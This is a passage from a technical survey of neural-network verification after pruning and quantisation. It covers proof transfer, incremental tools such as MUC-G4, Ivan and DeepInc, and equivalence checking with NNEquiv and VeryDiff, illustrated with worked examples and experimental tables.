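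Le and Cao's explanation remains untested because their tables give only the number of proofs. Pruning should reduce timeouts if it simplifies the search, and counterexamples if it makes the networks more robust, so separate counts of the two would help to tell these effects apart. Finetuning also complicates the comparison, since it gave the pruned networks extra training that the unpruned ones did not receive. An unpruned group with the same amount of extra training would show whether that matters.

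The frost guarantees are also very narrow. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, neighbouring shades in an 8-bit image are about 0.0039 apart. Even ε = 0.0009 is less than a quarter of that step, so the region around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image. The proofs are valid for the real-valued inputs in that region, but they don't cover a frost image with even one pixel a single shade brighter.

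### Using a pruned copy to find counterexamples

Pruning can also help to check a network that nobody intends to prune. The method of Pham and colleagues, who search a pruned copy for counterexamples to the original, has four steps:

1. Prune the original network.
2. Ask the integer programming solver Gurobi for inputs near a given image that raise a chosen wrong class's score as far as possible above the correct one on the pruned copy.
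3. Whenever Gurobi finds a better candidate, run it through the original network.
4. Stop if the wrong class also scores higher there. Otherwise let Gurobi continue until it finishes or the time runs out.

They tested this on 160 problems from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using networks with two or four hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. Here the limit of about 5 applied to the sum of all pixel changes. They gave Gurobi 300 seconds to solve each problem on the original network and on each of its 40 pruned versions, for 6,560 runs in all.

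This table shows how often the pruned copy led to a counterexample sooner than a direct search on the original. It leaves out the time spent on finetuning:

| Pruning by magnitude | 30% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights, no finetuning | 67.5% | 71.3% | 89.4% | 92.5% | 83.8% |
| weights, finetuned | 65.6% | 70.6% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| neurons, no finetuning | 75.0% | 78.8% | 70.6% | 72.5% | 65.0% |
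| neurons, finetuned | 59.4% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 46.3% |

Without finetuning, some pruned copies classified images hardly better than random guessing, yet they still led to counterexamples. Candidates found with the copy are checked on the original network, so the copy's resemblance to the original matters more than its accuracy. This may be why finetuning worsened the results after neuron pruning. Pham and colleagues suggest that it made the copy's weaknesses less like the original's.

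Finetuning improved the results for heavily weight-pruned copies, but searching the original network directly was generally faster once the finetuning time was included. Finetuning could still save time if an engineer had many images to check on the same network, because one finetuned copy could be used for all of them.

Random deletion did worse than magnitude pruning, and the gap widened as more weights were removed. With heavy pruning, the search found some counterexamples much sooner but timed out more often. Light pruning of the MNIST networks reduced the number of timeouts. All these comparisons are with Gurobi's own search on the original network, so they don't show whether the method would beat a dedicated attack, which looks for counterexamples without trying to prove anything.

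### Why a proof on the pruned copy does not transfer

Running the original network once confirms or rejects a counterexample, but a proof covers every input in the region, so no finite number of runs can confirm it.

The two-neuron network shows that a proof about a pruned copy may not hold for the original. Deleting the weight 1 from x₂ to neuron 1 produces a copy whose outputs lie between −0.2 and 0.2. If the specification is −0.5 ≤ y ≤ 0.5, a verifier can prove that the copy meets it, with a margin of 0.3 on each side. But at the input (0, 1), the original outputs 0.8 and the copy outputs −0.2. An engineer who searched only the copy and took the absence of counterexamples as a proof for the original would approve a network that breaks its specification.

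As in the earlier margin argument, a proof transfers from the pruned copy to the original if the copy's margin is larger than any change that pruning could have caused. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also gives a condition under which a failure transfers for classifiers. Let τ be a proven limit on how far any score can differ between the two networks anywhere in the region. If the correct class trails a rival by 2τ or more at some input on the copy, the original is not safe either. If the copy's smallest lead is between −2τ and 2τ, we can't tell from the copy whether the original is safe.

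Heavy pruning makes the copy easier to search but tends to increase τ, so proofs about the fastest copies to verify are often the hardest to transfer.

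## Reusing the original network's proof after pruning: MUC-G4

After pruning a verified network, an engineer must verify the pruned network against the same specification. The verifiers described so far would start the second proof from scratch, even though the two networks share most of their weights. Incremental verification keeps the parts of the old proof that still hold and searches again only where the old proof fails. MUC-G4, an incremental verification tool by Li and Li, stores the old proof as a list of minimal unsatisfiable cores, which are sets of conditions that cannot all hold at once but could if any one were removed.

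### Shrinking a contradiction to its core

For example, no number satisfies all three conditions x ≥ 3, x ≤ 1 and x ≤ 5. The first two contradict each other even without the third, and removing either of those two would end the contradiction, so they form a minimal core.

MUC-G4 collects such cores while it verifies the original network:

1. Write the network, the input region and the negated specification as one set of constraints.
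2. Choose on and off states neuron by neuron, which produces a search tree. The solver Z3 proposes the states, and a linear programming solver checks whether any input fits them.
3. When a branch has no solution, record its combination of states.
4. Drop every state that the contradiction doesn't need. What remains is a core.
5. Skip any later branch that contains a known core.

Short cores are valuable because they rule out more combinations of neuron states. In a network with 30 ReLUs, a core that names three neuron states rules out 2²⁷ of the 2³⁰ combinations. Short cores also take less time to recheck. Isac and colleagues similarly cut the average checking time for verification proofs by 30% to 88% by trimming unneeded steps.

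The two-neuron network from the earlier sections needs only three cores. The split on neuron 1 showed that y can't exceed 0.9 whether neuron 1 is on or off, regardless of neuron 2's state, so "neuron 1 on" and "neuron 1 off" are each a core for the upper limit. The linear relaxation proved the lower limit without any split, so the core for the lower limit contains no neuron states.

### Testing the cores on the pruned network

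Li and Li describe the pruned network by multiplying each weight in the old constraints by 1 if pruning kept it and by 0 if pruning deleted it. They treat deleting a neuron as deleting its connections, so every neuron stays in the constraints and no core refers to a missing neuron.

MUC-G4 then tests each core against the new constraints. If every core is still contradictory, the specification holds for the pruned network, because every combination of states contains at least one core. That coverage comes from the old search tree and doesn't depend on the weights. If a core is no longer contradictory, MUC-G4 searches the branches that contain it and leaves the others closed.

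Here is the test for two ways of pruning the example:

| Deleted weight | y > 0.9, neuron 1 on | y > 0.9, neuron 1 off | y < −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from x₂ to neuron 1 | contradictory, y ≤ 0.2 | contradictory, x₁ is never negative | contradictory, y ≥ −0.35 |
| 0.2, from x₂ to neuron 2 | possible, y reaches 1 | contradictory, y ≤ 0 | possible, y reaches −1 |

In the first row, all three cores remain unsatisfiable, so three small checks prove the specification without any new splits. In the second row, two cores become satisfiable, and a search with neuron 1 on soon finds the counterexample (0, 1).

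MUC-G4 can also start from an original network that violated its specification. It first looks for a counterexample on the path where it found the old one. It then tries the branches that the old search never reached, starting with the nearest, and turns to the old cores last.

### Why relaxed ReLUs still give valid cores

MUC-G4 replaces undecided neurons with the triangle relaxation from the section on bounding. A core found this way also holds for the exact network because the triangle contains the graph of ReLU. If no point in the triangle satisfies the constraints, no point on the graph does either.

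A solution inside the triangle may be a false alarm. If it is, MUC-G4 restores the exact ReLU for one neuron and tries again. It gives priority to neurons whose range is balanced around zero, which have a low score |u + l| / (u + |l|), where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's sum. In the example, neuron 1 ranges from −1 to 2 and scores 0.33, while neuron 2 ranges from −0.2 to 1.2 and scores 0.71. MUC-G4 therefore splits neuron 1 first, which settles the upper limit.

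The triangle's corners depend on l and u, so the second round of checks needs bounds computed for the pruned network. Pruning can make a stable neuron unstable. If a check still treated that neuron as always on, it would include impossible negative outputs and miss the zeros the neuron can output.

A core can also fail simply because the relaxation has become too loose for the new weights. A failed core therefore means that more searching is needed and doesn't by itself show that the pruned network is unsafe.

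### Eight pruned digit classifiers

Li and Li tested the method on eight small MNIST classifiers. Five had two hidden layers of 10 to 100 neurons each, and the others had three, six or twelve layers of 15. They pruned 20% of the connections in each and checked four images per network, with changes of up to 0.1 to every pixel, which makes 32 problems. For each problem they measured the share of old cores that were still contradictory after pruning:

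| Old cores still contradictory | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| 80–100% | 47.2% |
| 60–80% | 11.1% |
| 40–60% | 13.9% |
| 20–40% | 11.1% |
| 0–20% | 16.7% |

These percentages correspond to 17, 4, 5, 4 and 6 cases out of 36, four more than the 32 problems described, so the exact shares may be unreliable. The percentages still show that light pruning left most of the old proof intact in about half the cases and destroyed nearly all of it in one case out of six. Li and Li suspect that pruning had removed some crucial connections in the cases where nearly all of the proof was lost.

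On average, MUC-G4 was about 9.2 times faster than the same solver without the old cores, and it solved 19% of the cases that the plain solver had left unsolved. In three cases it was much slower than solving from scratch. Testing cores that no longer hold takes time, and old cores can steer the search towards the wrong branches.

The average speedup of 9.2 may not reflect a typical problem, because a few very large speedups can dominate an average of ratios. The baseline is also weak. Li and Li deliberately used an ordinary linear programming solver so that the search strategies of existing verifiers wouldn't influence the result, and they concede that overall performance may be unsatisfactory. A modern verifier such as α,β-CROWN might verify the pruned network from scratch faster than MUC-G4 can by reusing the old proof. Li and Li suggest using an existing verifier within MUC-G4 to solve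 the subproblems, which would be a more informative test.

### Quantised collision-avoidance networks

The second experiment used quantisation, which stores weights with less precision, for example by rounding 1.24 to 1.2. Rounding can change every weight slightly, whereas pruning changes a few weights completely.

Li and Li quantised the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system that several earlier experiments also used. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles for the other aircraft's position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advice: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The experiment covered two of the benchmark's standard safety properties.

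Far more of the old proofs still held than after pruning. All the cores remained contradictory in 17.4% of cases, and between 95% and 100% of them did in another 76.8%. The share never fell below 90%. MUC-G4 was about 14.1 times faster on average and solved 34.2% of the cases that the plain solver had left unsolved. Where it was slower, the difference was small, and most of those networks violated the property.

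Li and Li attribute the difference to the neurons' states, which rounding mostly preserves but pruning may change. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used different kinds of specification and different networks, one with five inputs and the other with 784. Pruning the ACAS Xu networks, or quantising the digit classifiers, would separate the effects of the compression method and the network.

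### Keeping the search tree: Ivan and DeepInc

Two earlier tools keep the old search tree. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents Ivan, which works with any branch-and-bound verifier. Ivan starts the new proof at the ends of the old tree's branches, so it doesn't repeat the bound calculations that failed higher up. It also scores each split by how much it tightened the bounds, removes those that helped little, and favours the useful ones if it has to split further. In a small worked example, a fresh proof takes nine bound calculations, starting from the old tree takes five, and starting from the trimmed tree takes three.

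The gains are largest on hard problems. On one digit classifier with weights rounded to 16 bits, trimming reduced a tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. The geometric mean speedup was 2.4x across all the image classifiers and 3.8x for ACAS Xu.

Ugare and colleagues also prove when the old tree is certain to suffice, for changes to the last layer only. The total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, may be at most

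margin / (‖C‖ · η)

where the margin is the smallest one left in the old proof, ‖C‖ is the length of the vector that defines the specification, and η is the greatest length of the last hidden layer's output vector. For the upper limit of the two-neuron network, the margin is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, ‖C‖ is 1, and η is √(2² + 1.2²), or about 2.33. The bound is therefore about 0.043. Pruning an output weight is certain to preserve the proof only if the weight is no larger than that, and both output weights in the example have size 1. The old tree may still work after a larger change, but a verifier has to check.

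*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) presents DeepInc, which is built on the constraint solver Marabou. DeepInc returns to each closed branch of the search on the original network, computes tight bounds there for the modified network, and checks whether they still give a contradiction. If they don't, it resumes the search from that branch.

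On five ACAS Xu networks with random changes to their weights, DeepInc was faster than Marabou in 81% of cases, and Marabou took about twice as long in total. Most of the advantage came from networks that violated their property, where DeepInc often found a new counterexample close to the old one. Where the property held, the gain was 61%, which is more relevant to an engineer whose original network is safe. The verdict for the modified network always matched the verdict for the original, so the experiment included no safe network that became unsafe when modified.

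### When finetuning changes the surviving weights

MUC-G4's pruning constraints assume that every surviving weight keeps its old value. Finetuning breaks this assumption, and the consequences can be serious. Suppose an engineer deletes the weight 1 from x₂ to neuron 1 in the example, which leaves outputs between −0.2 and 0.2. Finetuning then tries to restore the lost influence of x₂ and changes neuron 2's weight from 0.2 to −0.95. At the input (1, 1) the network now outputs

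ReLU(1) − ReLU(1 − 0.95) = 0.95

which breaks the limit of 0.9. Constraints with the old weight would still yield a proof, but for a network that nobody is going to use.

This is easy to fix because Li and Li's constraints for quantised networks already allow every weight to change. An engineer can put the finetuned weights into those constraints, with zeros for the deleted ones, and retest the cores. In the example, the core "neuron 1 on" then correctly fails. The method is still sound, but fewer cores may pass the retest. Li and Li did not measure how many pass when a network is both pruned and finetuned.

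The other tools' experiments give a rough idea. Ugare and colleagues applied random changes to every weight of five image classifiers and compared Ivan with a fresh proof:

| Change to each weight | Ivan's speedup across the five networks |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.29 to 1.97 |
| 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 |
| 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 |

At 10%, Ivan was slower than starting from scratch on four of the five. DeepInc did better on the ACAS Xu networks, where about 86% of the old contradictions still held when weights changed by up to 5%. Random noise is only a proxy for finetuning, which changes weights in a coordinated way to restore the old outputs and so might preserve more of the proof.

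Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% change is larger than what pruning and finetuning cause in practice. For pruning, this seems doubtful. If a network's weights follow a bell curve around zero, deleting the smallest 20% moves the weight vector by about 6.5% of its length, and deleting half of them moves it by about 27%, compared with 2% when every weight changes by 2%. By this measure, ordinary pruning falls in or beyond the range where Ivan's advantage disappeared. If finetuning leaves too little of the old proof usable, an engineer can instead compare the two networks directly, as the next section describes.

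### Proof templates and learned conflicts

Some specifications cover many input regions around the same image. For example, a 2 × 2 patch fits on an MNIST image in 729 positions, and each position gives a separate region to verify. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) presents FANC, a tool that speeds up these checks with templates. A template is a box of values at a hidden layer from which the remaining layers always produce an acceptable output. If a region's bounds at that layer fit inside the box, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

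FANC builds the templates on the original network, widens them slightly to suit the pruned one, and checks once that they still lead only to acceptable outputs. This check uses the pruned network's weights, so finetuning doesn't make it unsound. On classifiers with 10% to 90% of their weights pruned, FANC had a median speedup of 1.48 over the verifier DeepZ and a maximum of 2.8. These speedups are smaller than MUC-G4's, but FANC was tested on much heavier pruning and against a stronger baseline. Unlike MUC-G4, FANC is incomplete and leaves some regions undecided.

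Templates save time only if enough regions fit them. If a network has seven layers that take equally long to verify, and 60% of regions fit a template at the third, the templates save 0.6 × 4/7, or about 34%, of the verification time, minus the time spent building and matching them. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that templates at fixed layers slowed verification by up to 14% when few regions fitted.

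They trace this to unstable neurons. A template must treat a neuron as unstable if it is unstable in any region the template contains. If the regions have different unstable neurons, the template's bounds soon become too loose to prove anything. Their tool, FastCert, samples 200 regions first and uses templates only where they seem likely to help, which made it 1.13 times faster on average than the fixed choice. They reused proofs within a single network, but a template transferred to a pruned network has the same limitation.

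Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, store contradictory combinations of neuron states, much like MUC-G4's cores, but reuse them without rechecking. This is sound because each new query can only narrow the input region or shrink the set of forbidden outputs, and a combination that no input in a region fits can't be fitted by an input in a smaller part of it. Reuse sped up Marabou by a factor of up to 1.9. Pruning changes the network, so a stored combination may no longer be contradictory, as the failed core "neuron 1 on" showed. The method could still help after pruning, for instance when an engineer searches for the largest ε at which the pruned network is safe by checking successively smaller regions.

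| Method | What it carries over | Permitted changes to the network |
|---|---|---|
| MUC-G4 | minimal cores | deleted weights, or new values for all weights |
| Ivan | the trimmed search tree and the scores of its splits | new weights in the same layout |
| DeepInc | the closed branches of the search | new weights in the same layout |
| FANC | boxes at a hidden layer | new weights in the same layout, with similar values at each layer |
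| learned conflicts | contradictory combinations of states | none |

Li and Li say MUC-G4's main advantage over Ivan and DeepInc is that it can handle structural changes. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because an engineer can keep the original layout and set the deleted weights to zero, as MUC-G4's constraints do. Both older tools could then process a pruned network. Li and Li compared MUC-G4 only with their own solver, so it is an open question whether cores survive pruning better than a search tree does.

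## Using the original network as the specification: NNEquiv and VeryDiff

For many tasks, nobody can write a complete specification. Limits on a steering angle are easy to specify, but no list of inequalities on pixels defines a handwritten 7, and local robustness covers only inputs close to a few chosen images. An engineer who prunes a network can instead use the original network as the specification, since it may have been tested extensively. Equivalence verification checks whether the pruned network behaves like the original throughout an input region. NNEquiv, a tool from 2021, does this by enumerating paths through both networks. VeryDiff, from 2024, instead bounds the difference between them layer by layer.

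### Three kinds of equivalence

Pruning nearly always changes the function at least slightly, so exact equality is too much to ask. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, use three weaker conditions:

| Condition | What must hold for every input in the region |
|---|---|
| ε-equivalence | no output of the pruned network differs from the original's by more than ε |
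| Top-1 equivalence | both networks give the highest score to the same class |
| δ-Top-1 equivalence | both networks choose the same class wherever the original's confidence is at least δ |

Confidence here means the output of softmax, a function that turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For a class with score zᵢ, softmax divides e^zᵢ by the sum of e^zⱼ over all classes.

ε-equivalence suits numerical outputs such as a steering angle, but it doesn't guarantee equal labels. If the original scores a 7 at 4.1 and a 1 at 4.0, changing each score by 0.1 can reverse their order. Top-1 equivalence, on the other hand, permits large changes in the scores. A network that doubles every score still chooses the same classes.

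*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, which introduced NNEquiv, proves that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, and Teuber and colleagues prove the same for Top-1 equivalence. A yes-or-no problem is in coNP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, in this case an input on which the networks differ too much. A coNP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in coNP, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the networks.

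Verifying a single ReLU network against linear constraints is equally hard in this sense. The hardness proof for ε-equivalence takes such a problem and adds the constraints to a copy of the network, so that the copy differs from the original by at least ε exactly when a counterexample exists. These are worst-case results, so a particular pair of networks can still be easy to compare.

### The difference between the two-neuron networks

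The original network in the running example computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + 0.2·x₂) and outputs values from −0.8 to 0.8. The pruned network, which lacks the weight 0.2, outputs values from −1 to 1. From these ranges alone, we can conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 1.8, since the original might output −0.8 where the pruned network outputs 1.

No input produces that combination. Neuron 1 is the same in both networks, so it cancels when we subtract one output from the other. The sum in neuron 2 changes by 0.2·x₂, which is at most 0.2 in size, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The outputs therefore differ by at most 0.2, and they differ by exactly 0.2 at the input (0, 1).

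As in the earlier margin argument, if the original network's outputs stay within a range with a margin of at least ε, a proof of ε-equivalence shows that the pruned network's outputs stay within it too. Here ε is 0.2, so the proof would establish limits of −1 and 1 for the pruned network, but it doesn't establish the limits of −0.9 and 0.9, because they leave a margin of only 0.1.

A large difference doesn't always mean a violation, however:

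| What pruning removes | Largest change in y | −0.9 ≤ y ≤ 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| the weight 0.2 from x₂ to neuron 2 | 0.2 | fails |
| the weight 1 from x₂ to neuron 1 | 1 | holds |
| neuron 2 | 1.2 | fails |

The middle row is the network that met the limits but no longer performed its original task. An equivalence check with a small ε would reject it, whereas checking only the output range did not.

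### NNEquiv follows both networks path by path

NNEquiv extends the star-set enumeration described earlier from one network to two:

1. Push the input region through the original network, which gives one set for each feasible path.
2. Restrict the input region to the inputs that follow one of these paths and push it through the pruned network, splitting again where necessary.
3. On each resulting piece, both networks are affine. Subtract one map from the other and find the largest difference on that piece.

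The example has three pieces:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 in the original | Original | Pruned | Pruned minus original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.8·x₂ | x₂ | 0.2·x₂, from −0.2 to 0.2 |
| off | on | −x₁ − 0.2·x₂ | −x₁ | 0.2·x₂, from −0.2 to just below 0 |
| off | off | 0 | −x₁ | −x₁, from just above −0.2 to 0 |

The pruned network needs no further splits here because its neuron 1 switches along the same line as in the original network. If finetuning changed one of that neuron's weights from 1 to 0.999, the two lines would nearly coincide, leaving a thin sliver between them. Such slivers add work and can cause numerical errors in a linear programming solver. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* describes a solver that returned very different maxima for the same problem, depending on what it had solved before. NNEquiv therefore checks with exact fractions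 before it discards a branch as empty.

The 2021 experiments used nine pairs of networks, none of which was pruned. Four pairs were based on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, and five classified digits in 8 × 8 pixel images. The second network in each pair was either a retrained version of the first or a network trained to imitate it, sometimes with a different number of neurons. NNEquiv can compare such pairs because it does not need to match individual neurons.

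Exact enumeration took 54,390 seconds for all nine pairs. Approximating unstable neurons, splitting them only when necessary, and making two smaller improvements reduced this to 1,553 seconds. MILPEquiv, another tool, encodes both networks as one integer programming problem. It exceeded the three-hour limit on three of the four ACAS Xu pairs, while NNEquiv took between 85 and 327 seconds on each of the four. MILPEquiv was faster on four of the five digit pairs. In a separate test on 900 regions that each contained a known disagreement, NNEquiv found a counterexample in 890, and the better version of MILPEquiv found one in 315.

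The main limitation is the number of pieces, since a second network adds a second set of neurons to split on. Larger input regions also lead to more splits. When Teuber and colleagues later ran NNEquiv on pruned digit classifiers with 784 inputs, it proved ε-equivalence in none of 701 attempts.

### Tracking the difference layer by layer

Differential verification, introduced in *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020), takes less computation. It bounds the difference between the two networks directly, without determining exactly what either one computes. Like ReluVal's symbolic intervals, ReluDiff subtracts formulas instead of ranges wherever possible, so that shared inputs cancel.

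General verifiers lose much of this cancellation at unstable neurons. As a test, Paulsen and colleagues combined two identical networks into one that outputs their difference, which is always zero. ReluDiff proved in less than a second that the difference was small, while ReluVal timed out after several hours and DeepPoly could not prove it however long it ran.

It runs through the two networks in lock-step and stores a bound on the difference for every pair of corresponding neurons. At each connection it applies the rule

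change in product = new weight × change in value + change in weight × old value

and adds up the results to find the change in the next neuron's sum. In the example, x₂ has the same value in both networks and its weight in neuron 2 changes by −0.2, so the sum changes by −0.2·x₂. For the unchanged neuron 1, both terms are zero.

If the final bound is too wide, ReluDiff splits the input range that contributes most to the difference between the networks, which may not be the one that most affects either network's output. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, and no other tool in the comparison proved more than 413.

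Its weakness is that it often has to replace formulas with plain numbers at unstable neurons. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, replace these fixed limits with sloping planes and give some neurons' differences their own symbols, so that errors can cancel in later layers. For a small network with rounded weights, the bounds on the difference tighten as follows:

| Method | Bounds on the difference |
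|---|---|
| bound each network with Neurify's method, then subtract | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| sloping planes | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| sloping planes and extra symbols | −1.65 to 1.18 |

Both tools assume that the networks have the same layout. A pruned network meets this condition if its deleted weights are set to zero, as with the proof-reuse tools.

### VeryDiff and its third zonotope

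VeryDiff tracks differences with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ

where c is a fixed centre, the vectors g are called generators, and each e can be any number from −1 to 1. It is a star set whose only inequalities are these limits. Its smallest and largest values in any coordinate are the centre minus and plus the absolute values of the generators' entries, so no linear program is necessary.

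In the example, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5·e₁ and x₂ = e₂. Neuron 1's sum is therefore 0.5 + 0.5·e₁ + e₂, which ranges from −1 to 2. An affine map keeps the set exact, but an unstable ReLU needs a new generator to cover the approximation error. For neuron 1, the enclosing zonotope is

h₁ = 2/3·(x₁ + x₂) + 1/3 + 1/3·e₃

Suppose we push separate zonotopes through the original and the pruned network and then subtract them. The terms for the shared inputs e₁ and e₂ partly cancel, but the error terms for neuron 1 don't, because each network has its own, even though the neuron is identical in both. The resulting bounds on the difference are about −0.98 and 1.01. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which subtracting the zonotopes for two copies of the same small network gives bounds of −1 and 1, although the true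 difference is always zero.

VeryDiff avoids this by propagating a third zonotope for the difference alongside the other two. It starts at zero because both networks receive the same input. At affine layers VeryDiff uses essentially the same rule as ReluDiff. At a ReLU, each of the two paired neurons can be off, on or unstable, which gives nine cases. The table shows the original's output minus the pruned network's output in each case:

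| | Pruned: off | Pruned: on | Pruned: unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original: off** | 0 | minus the pruned sum | minus the pruned output |
| **Original: on** | the original sum | the previous difference | approximation |
| **Original: unstable** | the original output | approximation | approximation |

Six cases follow directly from the zonotopes that VeryDiff already has, although the output of an unstable neuron is itself an approximation. The other three need a new generator for the difference. If both neurons are unstable, the approximation relies on ReLU never enlarging a difference or reversing its sign.

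For neuron 1 in the example, the difference is zero before the ReLU and stays zero. Neuron 2 is unstable in the original and always on in the pruned network, so VeryDiff has to approximate. The possible difference in y falls to about 0.34:

| Method | Bound on the difference in y |
|---|---|
| subtract the exact output ranges | 1.8 |
| subtract the two zonotopes | 1.01 |
| propagate a difference zonotope | 0.34 |
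| exact difference | 0.2 |

This proves ε-equivalence for ε = 0.4 in one pass, but not for ε = 0.25, so VeryDiff would then split the input region. If it splits at x₂ = 0, neuron 2 is always on in both networks in the upper half, and the difference there is exactly 0.2·x₂. The lower half still contains the line where the original network's neuron 2 switches, so it needs further splits.

VeryDiff chooses which input to split by estimating how much each one affects the outputs, both directly and through the errors at unstable neurons. Because it splits only parallel to the axes, its developers don't guarantee completeness. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that instead splits on the sign of the difference between paired neurons. This outperformed splitting on individual neurons, but the experiments compared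 one network's outputs for two nearby inputs, so the method's value for pruned networks is still unknown.

### Results on pruned networks

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with other tools on two sets of pruned networks. In the ACAS Xu networks, pruning had removed 5% to 30% of the neurons, and ε was 0.05. In a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, pruning had removed 5% of the neurons, and ε was 1. Each tool had two minutes per problem.

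| Tool | ACAS Xu: proofs | ACAS Xu: counterexamples | Digits: proofs | Digits: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| Problems in total | 306 | 306 | 701 | 701 |

VeryDiff produced the most proofs on both sets. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on the digits, probably because it starts with dedicated attacks. Every tool ran on a single processor thread, which disadvantaged α,β-CROWN because much of its speed comes from GPUs.

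The third zonotope accounts for only part of VeryDiff's advantage. On the ACAS Xu networks, VeryDiff proved 149 cases without it and 150 with it, but on the digits the number rose from 23 to 352. Tracking the difference seems to matter most when a network has many inputs and splitting the input region achieves little.

It also raised the number of proofs from 106 to 484, out of 3,200 problems, for digit classifiers that had lost 21% or 51% of their weights and then been finetuned. VeryDiff still left about three quarters of the problems undecided.

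The benefit shrinks as the two networks' weights move apart, whether through heavier pruning or longer finetuning. It was also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two, probably because approximation errors build up from layer to layer. Teuber and colleagues also note that none of the available equivalence verifiers, including their own, fully accounts for rounding, so a proof with a very small margin might not hold for the network when it runs on a real computer.

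### Why class labels need a confidence threshold

The third zonotope made VeryDiff slightly worse at proving Top-1 equivalence. On the finetuned digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved 1,401 cases with the zonotope and 1,433 without it. Top-1 equivalence covers all inputs, including those where the original network's winning class has a lead close to zero, and a bound on how much pruning changes the lead can't settle these cases. For example, if VeryDiff has shown that pruning reduces the lead by at most 0.2, the pruned network may still choose another class where the original's lead is 0.1. Computing the bound takes time that VeryDiff could have spent on splitting.

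A confidence threshold leaves out the inputs with a small lead. If softmax gives class i a confidence of at least δ, then

(1 − δ)·e^zᵢ ≥ δ·(sum of e^zⱼ over all other classes) ≥ δ·e^zⱼ

for each rival class j. Taking logarithms gives a minimum lead of

zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ t, where t = ln(δ/(1 − δ))

For δ = 0.9, t is ln 9, or about 2.2. If pruning changes no score by more than 1.1, a class that leads by 2.2 can't fall behind. VeryDiff doesn't need this uniform bound. For each pair of classes, it solves a linear program to search for an input where the original network scores the first class at least t higher than the second, but the pruned network scores the second higher.

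We can turn the two-neuron network into a classifier by treating y as class A's lead over class B. At the input (0.1, −1), the original network outputs 0, a tie, while the pruned network outputs −0.1 and predicts B. Top-1 equivalence therefore fails, because any class that ties for the top score in the original must also have the top score in the pruned network. δ-Top-1 equivalence holds for δ = 0.55, because pruning changes y by at most 0.2 and a confidence of 0.55 requires a lead of slightly more than 0.2. It also holds for δ = 0.9, but the guarantee then covers no inputs, because the original's lead never exceeds 0.8, which is a confidence of 0.69.

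With two classes, the condition on the lead is equivalent to the one on confidence. With more classes, it also admits some inputs below the confidence threshold. For five classes and δ = 0.9, the top class can lead every other class by 2.2 with a confidence of only 0.69. Checking these extra inputs keeps the method sound but can cause false alarms.

### Pruned particle classifiers for CERN

Teuber and colleagues tested the confidence-based property on networks for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The collider produces data so quickly that custom hardware must decide in real time what to keep. A small neural network could help by sorting jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, into five classes.

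The group trained four networks with two or four hidden layers of 20 to 80 neurons, then produced 40 pruned networks by removing 10% to 50% of the neurons and training further. For each pruned network, they tried five sizes of input region and eight confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9999999, allowing ten minutes per problem.

VeryDiff proved 77 of the 1,600 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the cases that both tools solved, VeryDiff's median speedup was 324.5×, but that median comes from at most 18 cases, and α,β-CROWN again ran on a single processor thread.

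Tracking the difference also explains less of this result than the comparison suggests, since VeryDiff still proved 73 cases without the third zonotope. The zonotope mainly saved time, with speedups of up to 677-fold at δ = 0.99. In one case at δ = 0.9, VeryDiff found a proof in 300 seconds with the zonotope. Without it, VeryDiff had certified only 19% of the input region after ten minutes, despite four times as many splits. The gains shrank for thresholds very close to 1, where few inputs remain to check.

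VeryDiff found a real counterexample in 1,427 of the 1,600 cases, so most of these pruned networks were not equivalent to their originals under the conditions tested. The original networks were about 75% accurate, but several of the heavily pruned ones fell below 40%.

### Accepting a small share of disagreements

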